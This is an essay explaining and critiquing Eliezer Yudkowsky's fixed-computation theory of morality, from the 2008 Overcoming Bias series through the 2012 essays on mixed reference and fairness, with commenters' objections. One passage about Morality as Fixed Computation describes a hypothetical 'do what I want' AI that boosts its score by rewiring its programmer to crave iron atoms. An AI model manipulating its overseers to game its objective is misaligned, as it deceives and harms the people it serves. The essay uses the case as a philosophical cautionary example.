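# How Eliezer Yudkowsky restated his fixed-computation view of morality after 2008

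## What was the 2008 view, and why was it restated?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could find out. Questions about what to do belong to the rest of ethics. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, gives the example of whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Metaethical questions include what goodness is made of, or how one would compute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* also lists the puzzles of whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth, and how moral facts, if there are any, relate to facts about psychology and happiness.

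Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, spent much of the summer of 2008 writing a series of essays about morality for the blog Overcoming Bias. His fixed-computation view is that "right" refers to what one particular computation outputs, whatever anyone later comes to believe or want. He hoped to build an AI that would do what is right, so he needed to know what the word refers to. Many readers misunderstood the view, so he restated it in 2012 and later.

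Philosophers have standard labels for such answers. Cognitivists hold that moral sentences state something true or false, so "torture is wrong" is a claim, like "Paris is in France", and not just an expression of disgust. Moral realists add that some of these claims are true and that nobody's opinion makes them so. On their view, slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it. Anti-realists deny this. Relativists, whom philosophers often count as anti-realists, hold that a moral claim is true only by the standard of some person or culture. Leaving a sickly infant to die could then be permissible by Spartan standards and wrong by modern ones, with no further fact about which standard is correct. Yudkowsky is plainly a cognitivist, but it is much harder to say whether he is a realist, and much of the early argument was about that question.

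### The argument of the 2008 essays

In *Could Anything Be Right?* (July 2008), Yudkowsky starts by criticising his 1999 belief that he knew nothing about morality. He had thought it might even require human extinction, and he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the answer. He now argues, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that a person must get some things right about a subject before he can be wrong about the rest. Someone who thinks that beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all. Similarly, if a person has no idea what would count as an answer about morality, "I don't know what is right" means no more than the same sentence with a nonsense word in place of "right". An intelligent machine doesn't solve this problem, because somebody has to choose the program it runs, and a person who knows nothing about morality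 has no reason to expect one program to output it rather than another.

So anyone who asks what is right already has a starting point, a disposition to be moved by some considerations and arguments and not others. People can criticise any part of it, but only by using the other parts. One commenter objected that this addresses a worry about knowledge but not one about arbitrariness, because intuitions that people find in their DNA look no less arbitrary than a stone tablet reading "Thou shalt murder". The objection has some force, since Yudkowsky's argument shows that moral inquiry needs a starting point but gives no neutral reason to prefer the human one. He would reply that nobody can ask for such a reason from a neutral position.

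*The Meaning of Right*, the essay of 29 July 2008 that Yudkowsky presented as the culmination of the series, describes what the starting point contains. It begins with a child tied to a railway track and a switch that stops the train. If it is right to flip the switch, it is right to pull a string that flips it, and right to press a button that pulls the string. Value passes backward from effects to causes. A simple planning program does much the same thing. It searches forward from its possible actions and labels the situations it can reach, and it searches backward from its goal and labels whatever leads there. When the two sets of labels meet, it has a plan. In a machine built only to save children, the second label would mean "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky proposes that the human feeling of "should" is such a label seen from inside, and that it stands for a vast list of things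 that nobody can write out in full. The list includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and whether there was justice. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind about what belongs on it.

Yudkowsky thinks this does not reduce rightness to a trick of the brain, and he uses arithmetic as an example. A creature might see, without counting, what remainder any group of objects leaves when divided by five. Seventeen pebbles would look "remainder-two-ish" to it. The pebbles don't have this attribute in the way an electron has electric charge, but the creature is correct about them and would be mistaken if it saw remainder three. A property can therefore be factual without being a basic ingredient of the world, provided some stable procedure computes it.

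The view gets its name from Yudkowsky's claim that "right", as he uses the word, is a function that takes only a situation as input, rather than a person and a situation. Applying it therefore doesn't involve first looking up what someone wants. Suppose somebody slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill, but killing would still be wrong, because the word as he uses it today refers to a function whose output depends on whether anyone died, not on the state of his future brain.

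He made the same point in engineering terms ten days later, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (8 August 2008). He imagines an AI that follows the principle "do what I want". It scores 20 points when its programmer weakly desires X and 20 units of X exist, and 60 points when the programmer strongly desires Y and 30 units of Y exist. This AI can raise its score by rewiring the programmer to crave something durable and easy to make, such as iron atoms, and then filling the world with it. Yudkowsky considers some fixes and rejects them. If the designer caps the score, the AI will still prefer a programmer whose wants it can satisfy with near certainty. If the designer forbids it to alter the programmer, it can't even talk to him, because talking to people changes them.

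He explains the underlying fault by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is meant to work out two plus three. The second is meant to work out what it will itself display, so anything it displays is correct. Human beings, he says, are like the first calculator, except that they cannot read their own circuits. They ask a definite question, but they often get the answer wrong and could not state the question in full.

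The view also gives Yudkowsky a reply to G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore noticed that for any proposed definition of "good", such as "pleasant", someone can agree that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. He concluded that goodness is not the same as any such property. Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big function" are two pointers to one computation that nobody can put into words, and that if someone could write both out in full, the question would become whether A equals A. On this account, the question feels open because people cannot see what they are comparing. The reply is coherent, but the same ignorance prevents anyone from checking that the two pointers refer to the same computation.

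Yudkowsky openly declines to offer an argument that would persuade every possible mind. His standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that reasons well and cares only about how many paperclips exist. If shown that a plan will kill a child, it would agree, but it would still judge the plan only by how many paperclips it yields. He sees good reason to hope for agreement among neurologically intact humans, but no reason to hope for it beyond them.

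### Two misreadings

Yudkowsky says his present values only approximate those he would hold after hearing all the arguments. This remark and the pill case both rule out the cruder misreading of his view, that right is whatever I now want. He gives the example of a person who calls interracial marriage repugnant and appeals to the disgust as a moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that there is no general rule that people must obey their intuitions. The intuition has to be weighed along with everything else, including the thought that a marriage between consenting adults hurts no one.

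The philosopher Toby Ord offered a much more careful version, in which "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this too, and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why. Ord's reading was understandable, because Yudkowsky had himself described an ideal morality "that I would have if I heard all the arguments", which is similar. The two formulas give different answers when something other than an argument changes the person. The man who took the pill may still want to kill even when he knows every fact. Ord's formula then implies that he should kill, while Yudkowsky's implies that he should not, because the answer was fixed by what he meant by "should" before he took the pill.

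The other misreading is that "right" means whatever humans happen to want, rather than whatever one individual wants. Yudkowsky's statement that he had found "no foundation but humanity" gives this reading some support too. But the function he describes doesn't take humanity's opinions as an input, any more than it takes his own. If a drug in the water supply made everyone on Earth enjoy murder, murder would still cause as many deaths, and the function's output depends on those deaths. He makes the same point with an example of three people dividing a pie, one of them a psychopath who insists on having all of it. He says that a fair division is a third each, regardless of what everyone thinks is fair.

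Humans matter to the theory only because their brains contain the question. This is why their word "right" refers to this function and not the one a paperclip maximizer computes, and why anyone who wanted to discover the function would have to study humans. Both misreadings come from mistaking this fact about how the word got its meaning for the meaning itself.

### Reception from 2008 to 2011

Ord was not satisfied. In the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he agreed with "Robin", very probably the economist Robin Hanson, whose blog it was, that the position needed a short statement that critics could test. He then asked what generates the fixed question that, on Yudkowsky's view, each person has. Yudkowsky replied that this combined several separate issues. Evolution and cultural history cause a person to have the question, an AI would learn it by examining the person's brain,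 and the question itself justifies any answer. He added a second notion, the question as it would develop under moral argument, and conceded that this development need not end in a single system of values.

Ord challenged Yudkowsky with a simple example. Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would persuade her to value everyone's, and no argument would change her values after that. Ord asked whether her present moral question is about her own pleasure or the sum of everyone's. Yudkowsky's definitions seem to make the question include the arguments that would persuade her, and so to favour the sum, but that brings him back close to the summary he had rejected. Ord also asked about a person whose values change twice. With their first values they would approve of the second set, and with the second they would approve of the third, but with the first they would condemn the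 third. This case is hard for any theory that defines moral progress by what people would endorse given the values they start with.

Others argued over whether the view was relativism. Allan Crossman thought it was, because it made it an objective matter whether an act meets a given person's standard, but allowed nothing outside the standards to rank them. Ord agreed with him. Larry D'Anna disagreed, arguing that a relativist would hesitate to condemn a creature as alien as a paperclip maximizer, whereas he was quite willing to call it an abomination. I think most readers would now agree that Crossman described the structure of the view correctly. But "relativism" fits it badly in one respect, because Yudkowsky's speaker judges everybody by the same function, including the paperclip maximizer and his own drugged future self.

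The longest early discussion began on 29 January 2011, when lukeprog (2011), in *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?*, asked LessWrong's readers to explain the view to him. Lukeprog was Luke Muehlhauser, and his question drew some 375 comments. The highest-rated came from the philosopher Richard Chappell, who read Yudkowsky as treating "right" as a rigid designator. The term is Saul Kripke's, for a word that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is one. "The inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else might have invented them. On Chappell's reading, a speaker's idealised desires determine which goods "right" stands for, and from then on the word stands for those goods and not for the desires. Murder would therefore still be wrong if Chappell had a killer's desires, although a Chappell who had them would speak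 a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" came out true. (Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with rigid designation in 2012.)

Chappell thought this theory was better than simple subjectivism but still inadequate. He argued that two people can disagree about fundamental moral questions, whereas the theory implies they would be talking past each other. The theory also makes a person's own fundamental values right by definition, which seemed too easy to him. And he thought that in an adequately objective theory, desires would play no part in determining what "right" refers to. A commenter, komponisto, called the summary excellent but replied that no theory could meet this last demand, because information about morality exists only in minds. komponisto also argued that people can be wrong about their own values, since they know them only through imperfect introspection.

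Yudkowsky replied in the thread that the closest view to his in academic philosophy was known as "moral functionalism" and "analytical descriptivism". He held that moral propositions are true or false, but that not everyone who says "should" is talking about the same facts, which creates an illusion of disagreement. He therefore accepted the consequence that Chappell had found implausible in his first objection.

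When Muehlhauser asked whether anything besides Gary's preferences could justify saying what Gary should do, Yudkowsky called the question ill-formed. He argued that Gary asks what will help people have more fun, not what will match the preferences in Gary's brain. His proof was that Gary would refuse a pill that changed his preferences. The user wedrifid pointed out that a Gary who cared only about satisfying his current preferences would also refuse the pill, because it would make him stop pursuing them. The refusal therefore shows only that Gary is not trying to satisfy whatever preferences he ends up with.

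Muehlhauser also asked whether life or consciousness has value in itself. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether a heap of five pebbles is intrinsically prime or whether something outside the heap attaches the label. He wrote that the awfulness of a murder is exactly as intrinsic as the primeness of the heap, and that some minds care about awfulness and others about primeness.

These replies helped some people but not others. Muehlhauser, who had read the essays, said he still had not had his "Aha!" moment, though he thought another user, ata, had. XiXiDu said he was giving up on Yudkowsky's essays until he had learnt a lot more. The thread is a poor guide to how many readers misunderstood, because it opened with a request for help and so attracted puzzled readers. But several of these people had read closely and could question Yudkowsky directly, and they still disagreed about what he meant.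 According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky worried that the 2008 series had failed to convey its central point, and he tried a different approach in a later series, *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*.

### The texts in order

All of these are by Yudkowsky.

- 2004: *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper proposing that a very advanced AI should do what most people's extrapolated volitions would agree on, an extrapolated volition being what a person would want with more knowledge, more arguments considered and better self-understanding.
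- July 2008: *Could Anything Be Right?*
- 29 July 2008: *The Meaning of Right*.
- 8 August 2008: *Morality as Fixed Computation*, with further clarifications over the following days, among them *Inseparably Right* (9 August), *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (10 August) and *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (12 August).
- December 2012: *Mixed Reference* and *By Which It May Be Judged*, both in the epistemology series.
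- Mid-2010s: the entries for Arbital, a wiki-like site for explanations, on extrapolated volition as a moral theory, on coherent extrapolated volition, and on "rescuing the utility function", his rule for what to do when a valued thing turns out to be made of something unexpected.

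## How can a sentence be about physics and logic at once?

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared rightness to arithmetic, but he didn't work out a general theory of how words refer to things that are not physical objects until the autumn of 2012. In *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*, he looks for a rule that separates beliefs that could be true or false from meaningless noises, without excluding in advance anything that might turn out to be true. He covers causes first, then logic, and combines the two in *Mixed Reference* (5 December 2012).

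### Following causes to a thing

Yudkowsky's rule for physical things is that people can meaningfully talk only about what they could find by tracing causes and effects. He said in a comment on *The Fabric of Real Things* (October 2012) that he couldn't particularly recall reading this anywhere else.

Yudkowsky gives the fuller argument in *Causal Reference* (20 October 2012). Someone goes outside at various times and feels either brightness and warmth or darkness and cold. To explain the pattern, she supposes that something, "Sun", is sometimes in state 1 and sometimes in state 0. Yudkowsky argues that this thought is about the sun, and not about an anteater in Venezuela, because anyone who traced the real causes of her feelings of brightness would arrive at the sun. "Sun = 1" means that the sun is up, and not that it is down, because a visible sun very probably causes the feeling of brightness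 (he supposes a 95% chance), as state 1 does in her hypothesis.

He thinks words fail to refer where no such trail exists. Suppose our universe is a simulation, and the computer keeps two extra variables, each with two possible values, that have no effect on anything inside the simulation. Whenever Yudkowsky sneezes, the computer sets one variable to its second value and the other to its first. If he thinks "there is a variable that becomes 1 when I sneeze", nothing in the simulated world could settle which variable he means or which of its values is "1", though he might feel that the thought must be true or false. He makes a similar complaint about the theory that consciousness is an effect of the brain with no effects of its own, because consciousness then could not influence what philosophers say and write about it.

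Yudkowsky thinks people can talk meaningfully about things they can't observe. Once a spaceship crosses the cosmological horizon, nobody here can see it, and it may never affect anyone here again. People can still refer to it because they watched engineers build it and because their other observations support a law that matter doesn't vanish.

### Fixing a thing by axioms

Numbers are a problem for this rule. They have no location and cause nothing, so no trail of causes leads to the fact that 2 + 2 = 4. In *Logical Pinpointing* (2 November 2012), Yudkowsky imagines a speaker explaining numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. The speaker first says that zero is a number and that every number has a successor, the number after it. The logician pictures two numbers that succeed each other, so that 2 equals 0, and the speaker adds that zero is not the successor of any number. The logician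 then pictures a loop further along, with 3 equal to 1, and the speaker adds that two numbers with the same successor are the same number.

That still allows stray chains of numbers that don't start from zero, such as one that runs forever in both directions. The rule of induction removes them:

∀P [ (P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀x P(x) ]

Here S means "the successor of". In words, if a property holds of zero, and always passes from a number to the next one, then it holds of every number. A stray chain would break this rule, because the property of being on zero's chain holds of zero and passes from each number to the next, but is false of everything on the stray chain. The rule generalises about properties as well as objects, so it belongs to second-order logic. Yudkowsky returned to this point in *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (20 December 2012), because first-order logic, which generalises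 only about objects, cannot exclude stray chains.

Any two structures that obey all these rules have the same shape. Yudkowsky concludes that the word "number" needs the axioms to refer to anything definite, so they are not guesses about numbers. Apples in a bowl also obey the axioms as long as none appears or vanishes, so theorems about numbers predict what happens to the apples. Clouds don't obey them, since two clouds can merge into one. Yudkowsky admits that he cannot explain why logic is stable, or even ask the question in a way that makes sense.

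The economist Steven Landsburg, in *Accounting for Numbers*, objected that Yudkowsky has the order of meaning and inference backwards. In second-order logic, nobody can work out everything that follows from the axioms from the form of the sentences alone. A person has to understand the sentences first, so their meaning cannot come from inference. On Landsburg's view, Yudkowsky had accounted for numbers only by taking sets for granted. This is a serious objection to a theory of where mathematical meaning comes from, but it has little effect on what follows, because the usual step-by-step definitions of addition and multiplication are enough to prove that two times three is six without the induction rule.

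### The six that is not on the table

Yudkowsky opens *Mixed Reference* with a passage from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, in which Death challenges his granddaughter to grind up the universe and find a single atom of justice. He then points to two piles of apples, one of two and one of three, and says that the numbers of apples, multiplied together, make six. What does that sentence refer to? He gets from the table to the answer in four steps:

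1. The speaker picks out the stuff on the table as the cause of what she sees.
2. She classes it as apples.
3. She counts each pile, marking the apples as she goes so that she counts none of them twice, and gets two and three.
4. She multiplies. The axioms of arithmetic settle that the answer is six, even if she makes a mistake and gets seven.

The second step may look suspicious because fundamental physics contains no apples. Yudkowsky replies that an engineer's model of the airflow around a Boeing 747 may not represent quarks, yet the aircraft is made of quarks and really has wings. "There are apples on the table" can be true or false as long as people have some way of sorting the possible arrangements of particles into those that count as apples on a table and those that don't.

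The six appears nowhere in the physics, neither in the five apples on the table nor in the laws of nature. But the sentence isn't pure mathematics either, because its truth depends on how many apples are in each pile. If someone eats an apple from the pile of three, the product drops to four and the sentence becomes false, though 2 × 3 = 6 is still true. The sentence also carries information about the table. If there are two piles, it is true only if they hold one and six apples, or two and three.

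Yudkowsky's shorthand for this is running a logical function over the physical universe. A logical function is a rule that takes a description of the world and returns an answer. Counting is also such a function, so on his account even "there are five apples on the table" is partly about logic, and mixed reference must be extremely common.

### If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy

In his second, harder example, he compares "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have". The first seems true because somebody certainly shot Kennedy, but the second seems false unless a conspiracy had another gunman waiting.

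A sentence of the second kind is a counterfactual, and causality researchers have a standard way to evaluate counterfactuals. They start with a model of what caused what. They remove the links from the event "Oswald shoots" to its causes, set the event to "did not happen", and recalculate everything that depends on it. If the model contains no backup gunman, Kennedy doesn't get shot.

Yudkowsky thinks a causal model is true or false of the actual world, in which there was no conspiracy, and a counterfactual is the result of applying the recalculation to that model. Many people hold instead that such counterfactuals are what a causal model means and what distinguishes it from a list of correlations, so the model is true because its counterfactuals are true. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot be right, because there is nothing for the counterfactuals to match. Oswald fired and Kennedy died in the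 only universe there is, and it contains no arrangement of particles in which Oswald held back. The counterfactual answer is still correct, like the six, though it isn't located anywhere.

Yudkowsky adds that human brains do this recalculation so quickly and automatically that "nobody else would have shot him" feels like an ordinary fact. He had said something very similar about the feeling of "should" in *The Meaning of Right*. The example assumes that causal links are part of the physical world, in addition to the regular patterns that statisticians record. Otherwise, causal models could not be true by direct comparison with the world. A philosopher who doubts this assumption could say that Yudkowsky has hidden a third ingredient by calling it physics.

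### The project and the thesis

Yudkowsky's Great Reductionist Project is the work of showing how one kind of sentence after another gets its meaning from physical and logical reference, with both in a form precise enough for logic or computation. His Great Reductionist Thesis is the claim that this work can eventually succeed for everything meaningful.

The thesis could therefore be true while the project is far from finished. Deleting a troublesome item from the list doesn't count as progress. A naive picture of free will contains physics, logic and, as a separate ingredient, choices. If someone just deletes the choices, people become slaves pushed around by physics, and Yudkowsky thinks that picture is also wrong. A real reduction would explain what choices are. He points out that people could give only vague answers about what a "cause" was until somebody invented causal models.

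Yudkowsky admits that his own picture of the world still has an unexplained extra ingredient, which he calls "magical reality fluid". In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of an outcome as the square of the size of a quantity called its amplitude. Yudkowsky thinks of the outcomes as different worlds, so for him the rule seems to measure how real each world is. If the rule were a basic law, degrees of realness would be a third kind of thing beside physics and logic, and the exponent could just as well have been 1.99999 instead of 2.

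Degrees of realness also come up in anthropics, the study of what people should infer from their own existence. Making more copies of a person seems to make that person's experiences more likely in some sense, and nobody has explained how. But Yudkowsky can't drop the idea, because of Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by chance out of chaos, with a moment of experience just like his. Without degrees of realness, he says, he could not claim that his lawful copies are more common than his Boltzmann copies, and he would have to expect his experiences to dissolve in the next instant.

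Yudkowsky also rejects several philosophical theories because he thinks they try to add something to physics and logic. Some philosophers treat conscious experience as fundamental, some hold that merely possible worlds are real, and some argue from what they can conceive without explaining what conceiving is. He ends by applying the same standard to morality, arguing that if moral sentences mean anything, their meaning cannot depend on adding morality as another ingredient.

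### Why two?

A commenter asked almost immediately why there should be exactly two kinds of thing. Yudkowsky replied that there might turn out to be one, if someone reduced logic to physics or physics to mathematics. He argued against a third kind on the grounds that physics and logic are both "crisp" and no proposed third kind is. Another commenter noted that he had argued for two kinds without showing that there are no others, and that this essay could have introduced experiences as a third kind without contradicting the earlier ones. That objection seems correct, since Yudkowsky relies on a record of past successes and a preference for sharp concepts and does not prove his claim.

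When the user dspeyer asked how confident anyone should be in the thesis, Yudkowsky himself treated it as a bet. He replied that if reductionism has been right the last 300 times, people should be very confident about the next case but see a substantial chance of a failure before the thousandth. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such questions, gives about 99.7% for the next case and only about 30% for reaching the thousandth without a failure.) Someone complained that he was cheating by reclassifying every failure as a case nobody has solved yet.

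He then gave the project a roughly 50% chance of working as he had described it. He would count reduction to a single kind of thing as success and a need for magical reality fluid as failure. He put 95% on reductionism being right the next time for anthropics and reality fluid, and more than 99% for matters that confused him less. He was unsure how to bet on free will, because he didn't know whom he would accept as a judge among people who didn't think the question already settled. He partly answered the complaint about cheating by naming a result that he would accept as a defeat. Judging by these odds, much of his doubt concerned problems that nobody had raised yet.

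The theory of morality doesn't need the whole thesis, which has only an even chance of being true. It needs only moral sentences to reduce to physics and logic. If physicists found that they had to treat reality fluid as a basic ingredient, that would not make goodness one too.

### Can the thesis be stated in its own terms?

A more technical objection is that the thesis may undermine itself. It is a claim about everything meaningful, so it must apply to itself. If nobody can express it in terms of physics and logic, it is meaningless by its own standard and therefore not true.

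Two users, Esar and RobbBB, argued about this at length. Esar pointed out that a sentence about the physical world, such as "The cat is on the mat", excludes some ways the world could have been. But the claim that this sentence is meaningful seems to exclude nothing, and the thesis is a claim about meaningfulness. The thesis is not a truth of logic either, so it seems to fit neither category. RobbBB replied that English speakers could have used those words differently, or as gibberish, so their having a meaning is an ordinary fact about the world. He also thought the thesis was an empirical claim, because people could have lived in a world with irreducible conscious experiences.

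They also disagreed about whether the thesis covers all meaningful statements or only true ones. RobbBB preferred the narrower version, but Esar argued that it implies the wider one. The negation of any false statement is true, so the narrower version implies that the negation can be expressed in physical and logical terms. Putting "not" in front of that negation then expresses the false statement in the same terms. RobbBB accepted the argument and proposed a weaker thesis, that every truth follows from the physical and logical truths together with definitions of the other words. "There are no ghosts" would then follow from a complete list of what exists, the fact that the list is complete, and the meaning of "ghost". Esar had meanwhile asked Yudkowsky which version he intended, and got two replies that seemed to conflict. The second contained what Yudkowsky later called a very unfortunate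 typo.

His considered answer in the comments under *Mixed Reference* separates three questions:

- What can be real?
- What should an AI be able to represent, given that its designers are unsure what can be real? Yudkowsky doubts that time travel is possible, but he would want an AI to be able to consider it.
- What can people argue about in English? This takes in almost anything, including a rock so heavy that God can't lift it, which God then lifts.

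Yudkowsky says the thesis answers the question of what can be real. He thinks a finished theory could describe in pure logic a class of possible universes and the ways a mind could represent them. "Reality falls within this class" would then be a claim about the physical world, so the thesis could be stated in its own terms. He imagines it being refuted, for example, by a special sense that gives direct knowledge of God and that no computation or set of axioms could capture. He also agreed that if magic turned out to work, it would be a strong hint that his whole framework was wrong.

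This answers the charge of self-contradiction but raises another problem. Yudkowsky concedes that many denials of the thesis, including his own example of the special sense, can be argued about in English but may not be meaningful by his stricter standard. Giving a claim 50% is odd if one cannot coherently describe how it would be false. RobbBB had earlier made a similar point, that if the denial were meaningless, Yudkowsky should be close to 100% confident. The reality-fluid condition helps because it describes at least one fairly definite way the thesis could be false. RobbBB also suspected that the thesis had shrunk to the claim that an AI could in principle represent every fact. A universe made entirely of minds might pass that test if it had a logical structure, yet few people would take that as support for the thesis's claim about physics.

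### Carnap's version

Yudkowsky believed the thesis as a whole was original, though many of its parts were not. A commenter called Mardonius thought it sounded extremely similar to Rudolf Carnap's position around 1950. Carnap was a leading logical empiricist, one of a group of philosophers who wanted to translate every meaningful statement into logic plus reports of experience or observation. Yudkowsky skimmed an encyclopedia article on the movement, saw nothing similar and asked for details.

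Another commenter cited earlier thinkers, beginning with David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that a book containing neither mathematics nor experimental reasoning should be burned. In 1928 Carnap tried to build up scientific knowledge from private experiences. His colleague Otto Neurath objected that private experiences could not support a science that people share, and Carnap moved to statements about instruments, such as "the voltmeter reads 10 volts". This change brought his two ingredients close to Yudkowsky's.

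The commenter saw a large difference between Carnap, who was proposing a language for science and would have dismissed "only physics and logic exist" as meaningless metaphysics, and Yudkowsky, who is making a claim about what is real. Yudkowsky's account of physical reference is also broader, since his speaker refers to the sun itself and not just to her sensations or an instrument reading. But Mardonius was right to name Carnap, because the basic division was not new.

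Carnap held that moral judgements are disguised commands, neither true nor false. But Yudkowsky thinks they can be true, and he uses mixed reference to explain how.

### What the 2008 view gained

In 2008 a critic could accept everything Yudkowsky said about pebbles and remainders and still ask what sort of fact a moral fact could be, if it was neither an arrangement of atoms nor a theorem. Yudkowsky can now answer that many uncontroversial truths are neither, such as the product of the apples, and his next essay treats fairness the same way. He can also say more exactly why opinions don't decide what is right. The product depends on the apples on the table and the rule for multiplying, but not on what anyone believes about multiplication, and he thinks "right" works the same way.

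But arithmetic is easier to specify than morality. Its axioms are short, and the imaginary logician could keep asking questions until only one structure was left. Nobody can do this for "right", which Yudkowsky had already said stands for a list too long to write out. He still has to explain what makes a speaker's word refer to one moral function and not to a slightly different one.

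## How does the 2012 essay make fairness and rightness matters of logic?

Yudkowsky published *By Which It May Be Judged* on 10 December 2012, five days after *Mixed Reference*. In it he treats moral sentences the way he had treated the product of the apples. He begins with fairness because he can write down the rule for it in a simple enough case.

### Three people and a pie

Yudkowsky reworks his pie example from 2008. Zaire, Yancy and Xannon notice a pie at the same moment. None of them made it, and it lies on land nobody owns. Zaire wants the whole pie, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks the fair division is the one that takes equal account of everybody's ideas of fairness.

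Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. Fairness can get much more complicated, for instance if one person did most of the baking, but Yudkowsky has deliberately removed every such difference from his example. All that is left of fairness here is the mathematical procedure of dividing the pie into equal parts, which gives each of the three people a third. That answer is correct even if Zaire grabs the pie and runs, just as it can be correct that nobody else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't, even though Oswald did.

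Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky has won by choosing a definition that suits him. Yudkowsky replies that he is no more bullying anyone than mathematicians are when they use axioms to say what they mean by "numbers". Equal division likewise says what he means by "fair". People rarely notice this because they already have a rough picture of fairness, as they do of 0, 1, 2 and so on. One could recover the axioms by asking them enough questions about that picture.

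He thinks Xannon's proposal fails because it has no such starting point. "Fair is whatever everyone thinks is fair" has the same form as "fzeem is whatever everyone thinks is fzeem", which leaves fzeem undefined.

A little arithmetic shows how far this is right. Suppose Zaire claims that it is fair for him to have everything, and Xannon's rule is to average all three opinions. If x is the share that Xannon's rule gives Zaire, then

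x = (1 + 1/3 + x) / 3

so x is two thirds, and the other two get a sixth each. The rule is circular, but it gives a definite answer in this case. However, the answer comes entirely from Zaire and Yancy, whose ideas of fairness don't mention anyone's opinions. If all three adopted Xannon's rule, the equation would become x = x, and every division would satisfy it. (The rule also rewards Zaire for asking for too much.) So Yudkowsky is right that somebody must mean something else by "fair" before people can take a vote on it.

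None of this gives Zaire a reason to hand over two thirds of the pie. He can accept that his plan is unfair and carry on eating. Yudkowsky allows for this when he explains why people disagree about fairness in more complicated cases. He gives three possible sources of disagreement:

- Someone reasons badly from axioms that both sides share. Suppose there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive. A person with a sophisticated idea of equity might conclude that they should still cut it into thirds, when his axioms really imply a lottery with equal chances. Yudkowsky calls this a mistake because it doesn't follow from the axioms, and not because he dislikes it.
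- Someone has a false picture of the world. He may think there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't count morally.
- The two sides use "fair" for different functions. In that case there is no fact that they disagree about, and they simply want different things.

The list is clear but hard to use. Two business partners might disagree about whether to divide their profits by the hours each worked or by the money each put in. They may share one idea of fairness that one of them has misapplied, or they may have two different ideas. They could check by writing out their axioms, but neither can do that. In 2011 Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's theory turns real moral disagreements into cases of people talking past each other. Yudkowsky can now reply that only some disagreements are like that, but he has no test for telling which.

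### Could a physical change make it good to kill babies?

In Pratchett's novel, Death tells his granddaughter Susan that people act as if there were some rightness in the universe by which it may be judged. Yudkowsky took his title from that line. He thinks Susan should have answered that when people judge the universe, they compare it with something that isn't in it, as they do when they compare the product of two heaps of apples with the number six.

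Many people would still like to find morality on a great stone tablet somewhere. Yudkowsky argues that their own intuitions rule this out, and he adapts an argument from Plato's *Euthyphro*. In that dialogue Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Atheists often ask a modern version, which is whether torturing people would be good if God commanded it. Most people say it wouldn't, so it seems that God's commands are not what makes things good. Yudkowsky extends the argument from God to every physical thing:

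1. If some physical thing set the standard of right and wrong, then a change to that thing could make it good to kill babies.
2. No physical change could make it good to kill babies.
3. So no physical thing sets the standard.
4. Everything meaningful comes down to physics and logic.
5. So the standard is logical.

The first step applies only to the standard for judging acts, because physical changes can alter which acts are right. If someone carries the child off the railway track, there is no longer any reason to flip the switch.

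People who think rightness depends on what humans want will reject the second step, because on their view a big enough physical change to human brains would change what is right. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that most people don't think of morality this way, and he says only that his conclusion follows from standard intuitions. His argument therefore doesn't work against someone who has already given up those intuitions.

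If the second step is true, the standard of right and wrong is the same in every possible world, so basic moral truths are what philosophers call necessary. Yudkowsky wants the stronger conclusion that they are truths of logic. He says that the mark of a logical truth is that nobody can concretely picture a coherent world in which it is false. But Kripke gave an example of a necessary truth that isn't a truth of logic. On his view, water is H2O in every possible world, because a world with some other clear liquid in its rivers would be a world without water. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have worked it out by logic.

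Even in mathematics, people's ability to picture something is a poor guide to whether it is logically possible. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. A counterexample turned out to be logically impossible, but no mathematician could have learnt this by trying to picture one.

Other philosophers have accepted the first three steps and drawn different conclusions. Moore agreed that goodness isn't a physical property, but he thought it was a simple property of its own kind. Some theists hold that God is good by nature and could not have been otherwise, so nobody could change what is right by changing God. Only the fourth step, which restates the Great Reductionist Thesis, excludes these views. So someone who already accepts the thesis can use the *Euthyphro* argument to decide whether morality is a matter of physics or logic, but the argument gives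 no reason to accept the thesis.

Yudkowsky also wants to show that his view is not anti-realist. On his account, moral statements are true or false, and logic determines which, given the physical facts. He thinks people who accept a world of physics and logic are mistaken to conclude that morality must be a lie. He compares this mistake to giving up on free will because brains obey physical laws.

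### Elegance and vowels

Yudkowsky admits he knows of no explanation that reliably convinces people morality survives this analysis. Many feel that a dry logical function can't account for the bright feeling that goes with goodness. He replies by starting with a simpler feeling, the joy he gets from an unusually neat mathematical proof.

Some set of circuits in his brain produces this joy when a proof is unexpectedly short or surprisingly general. Yudkowsky argues that elegance is more than those circuits switching on, because simplicity can be defined without mentioning anyone's feelings. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The feeling of elegance is about something of this kind, so it can be accurate or mistaken, and a proof can be elegant even if nobody ever reads it.

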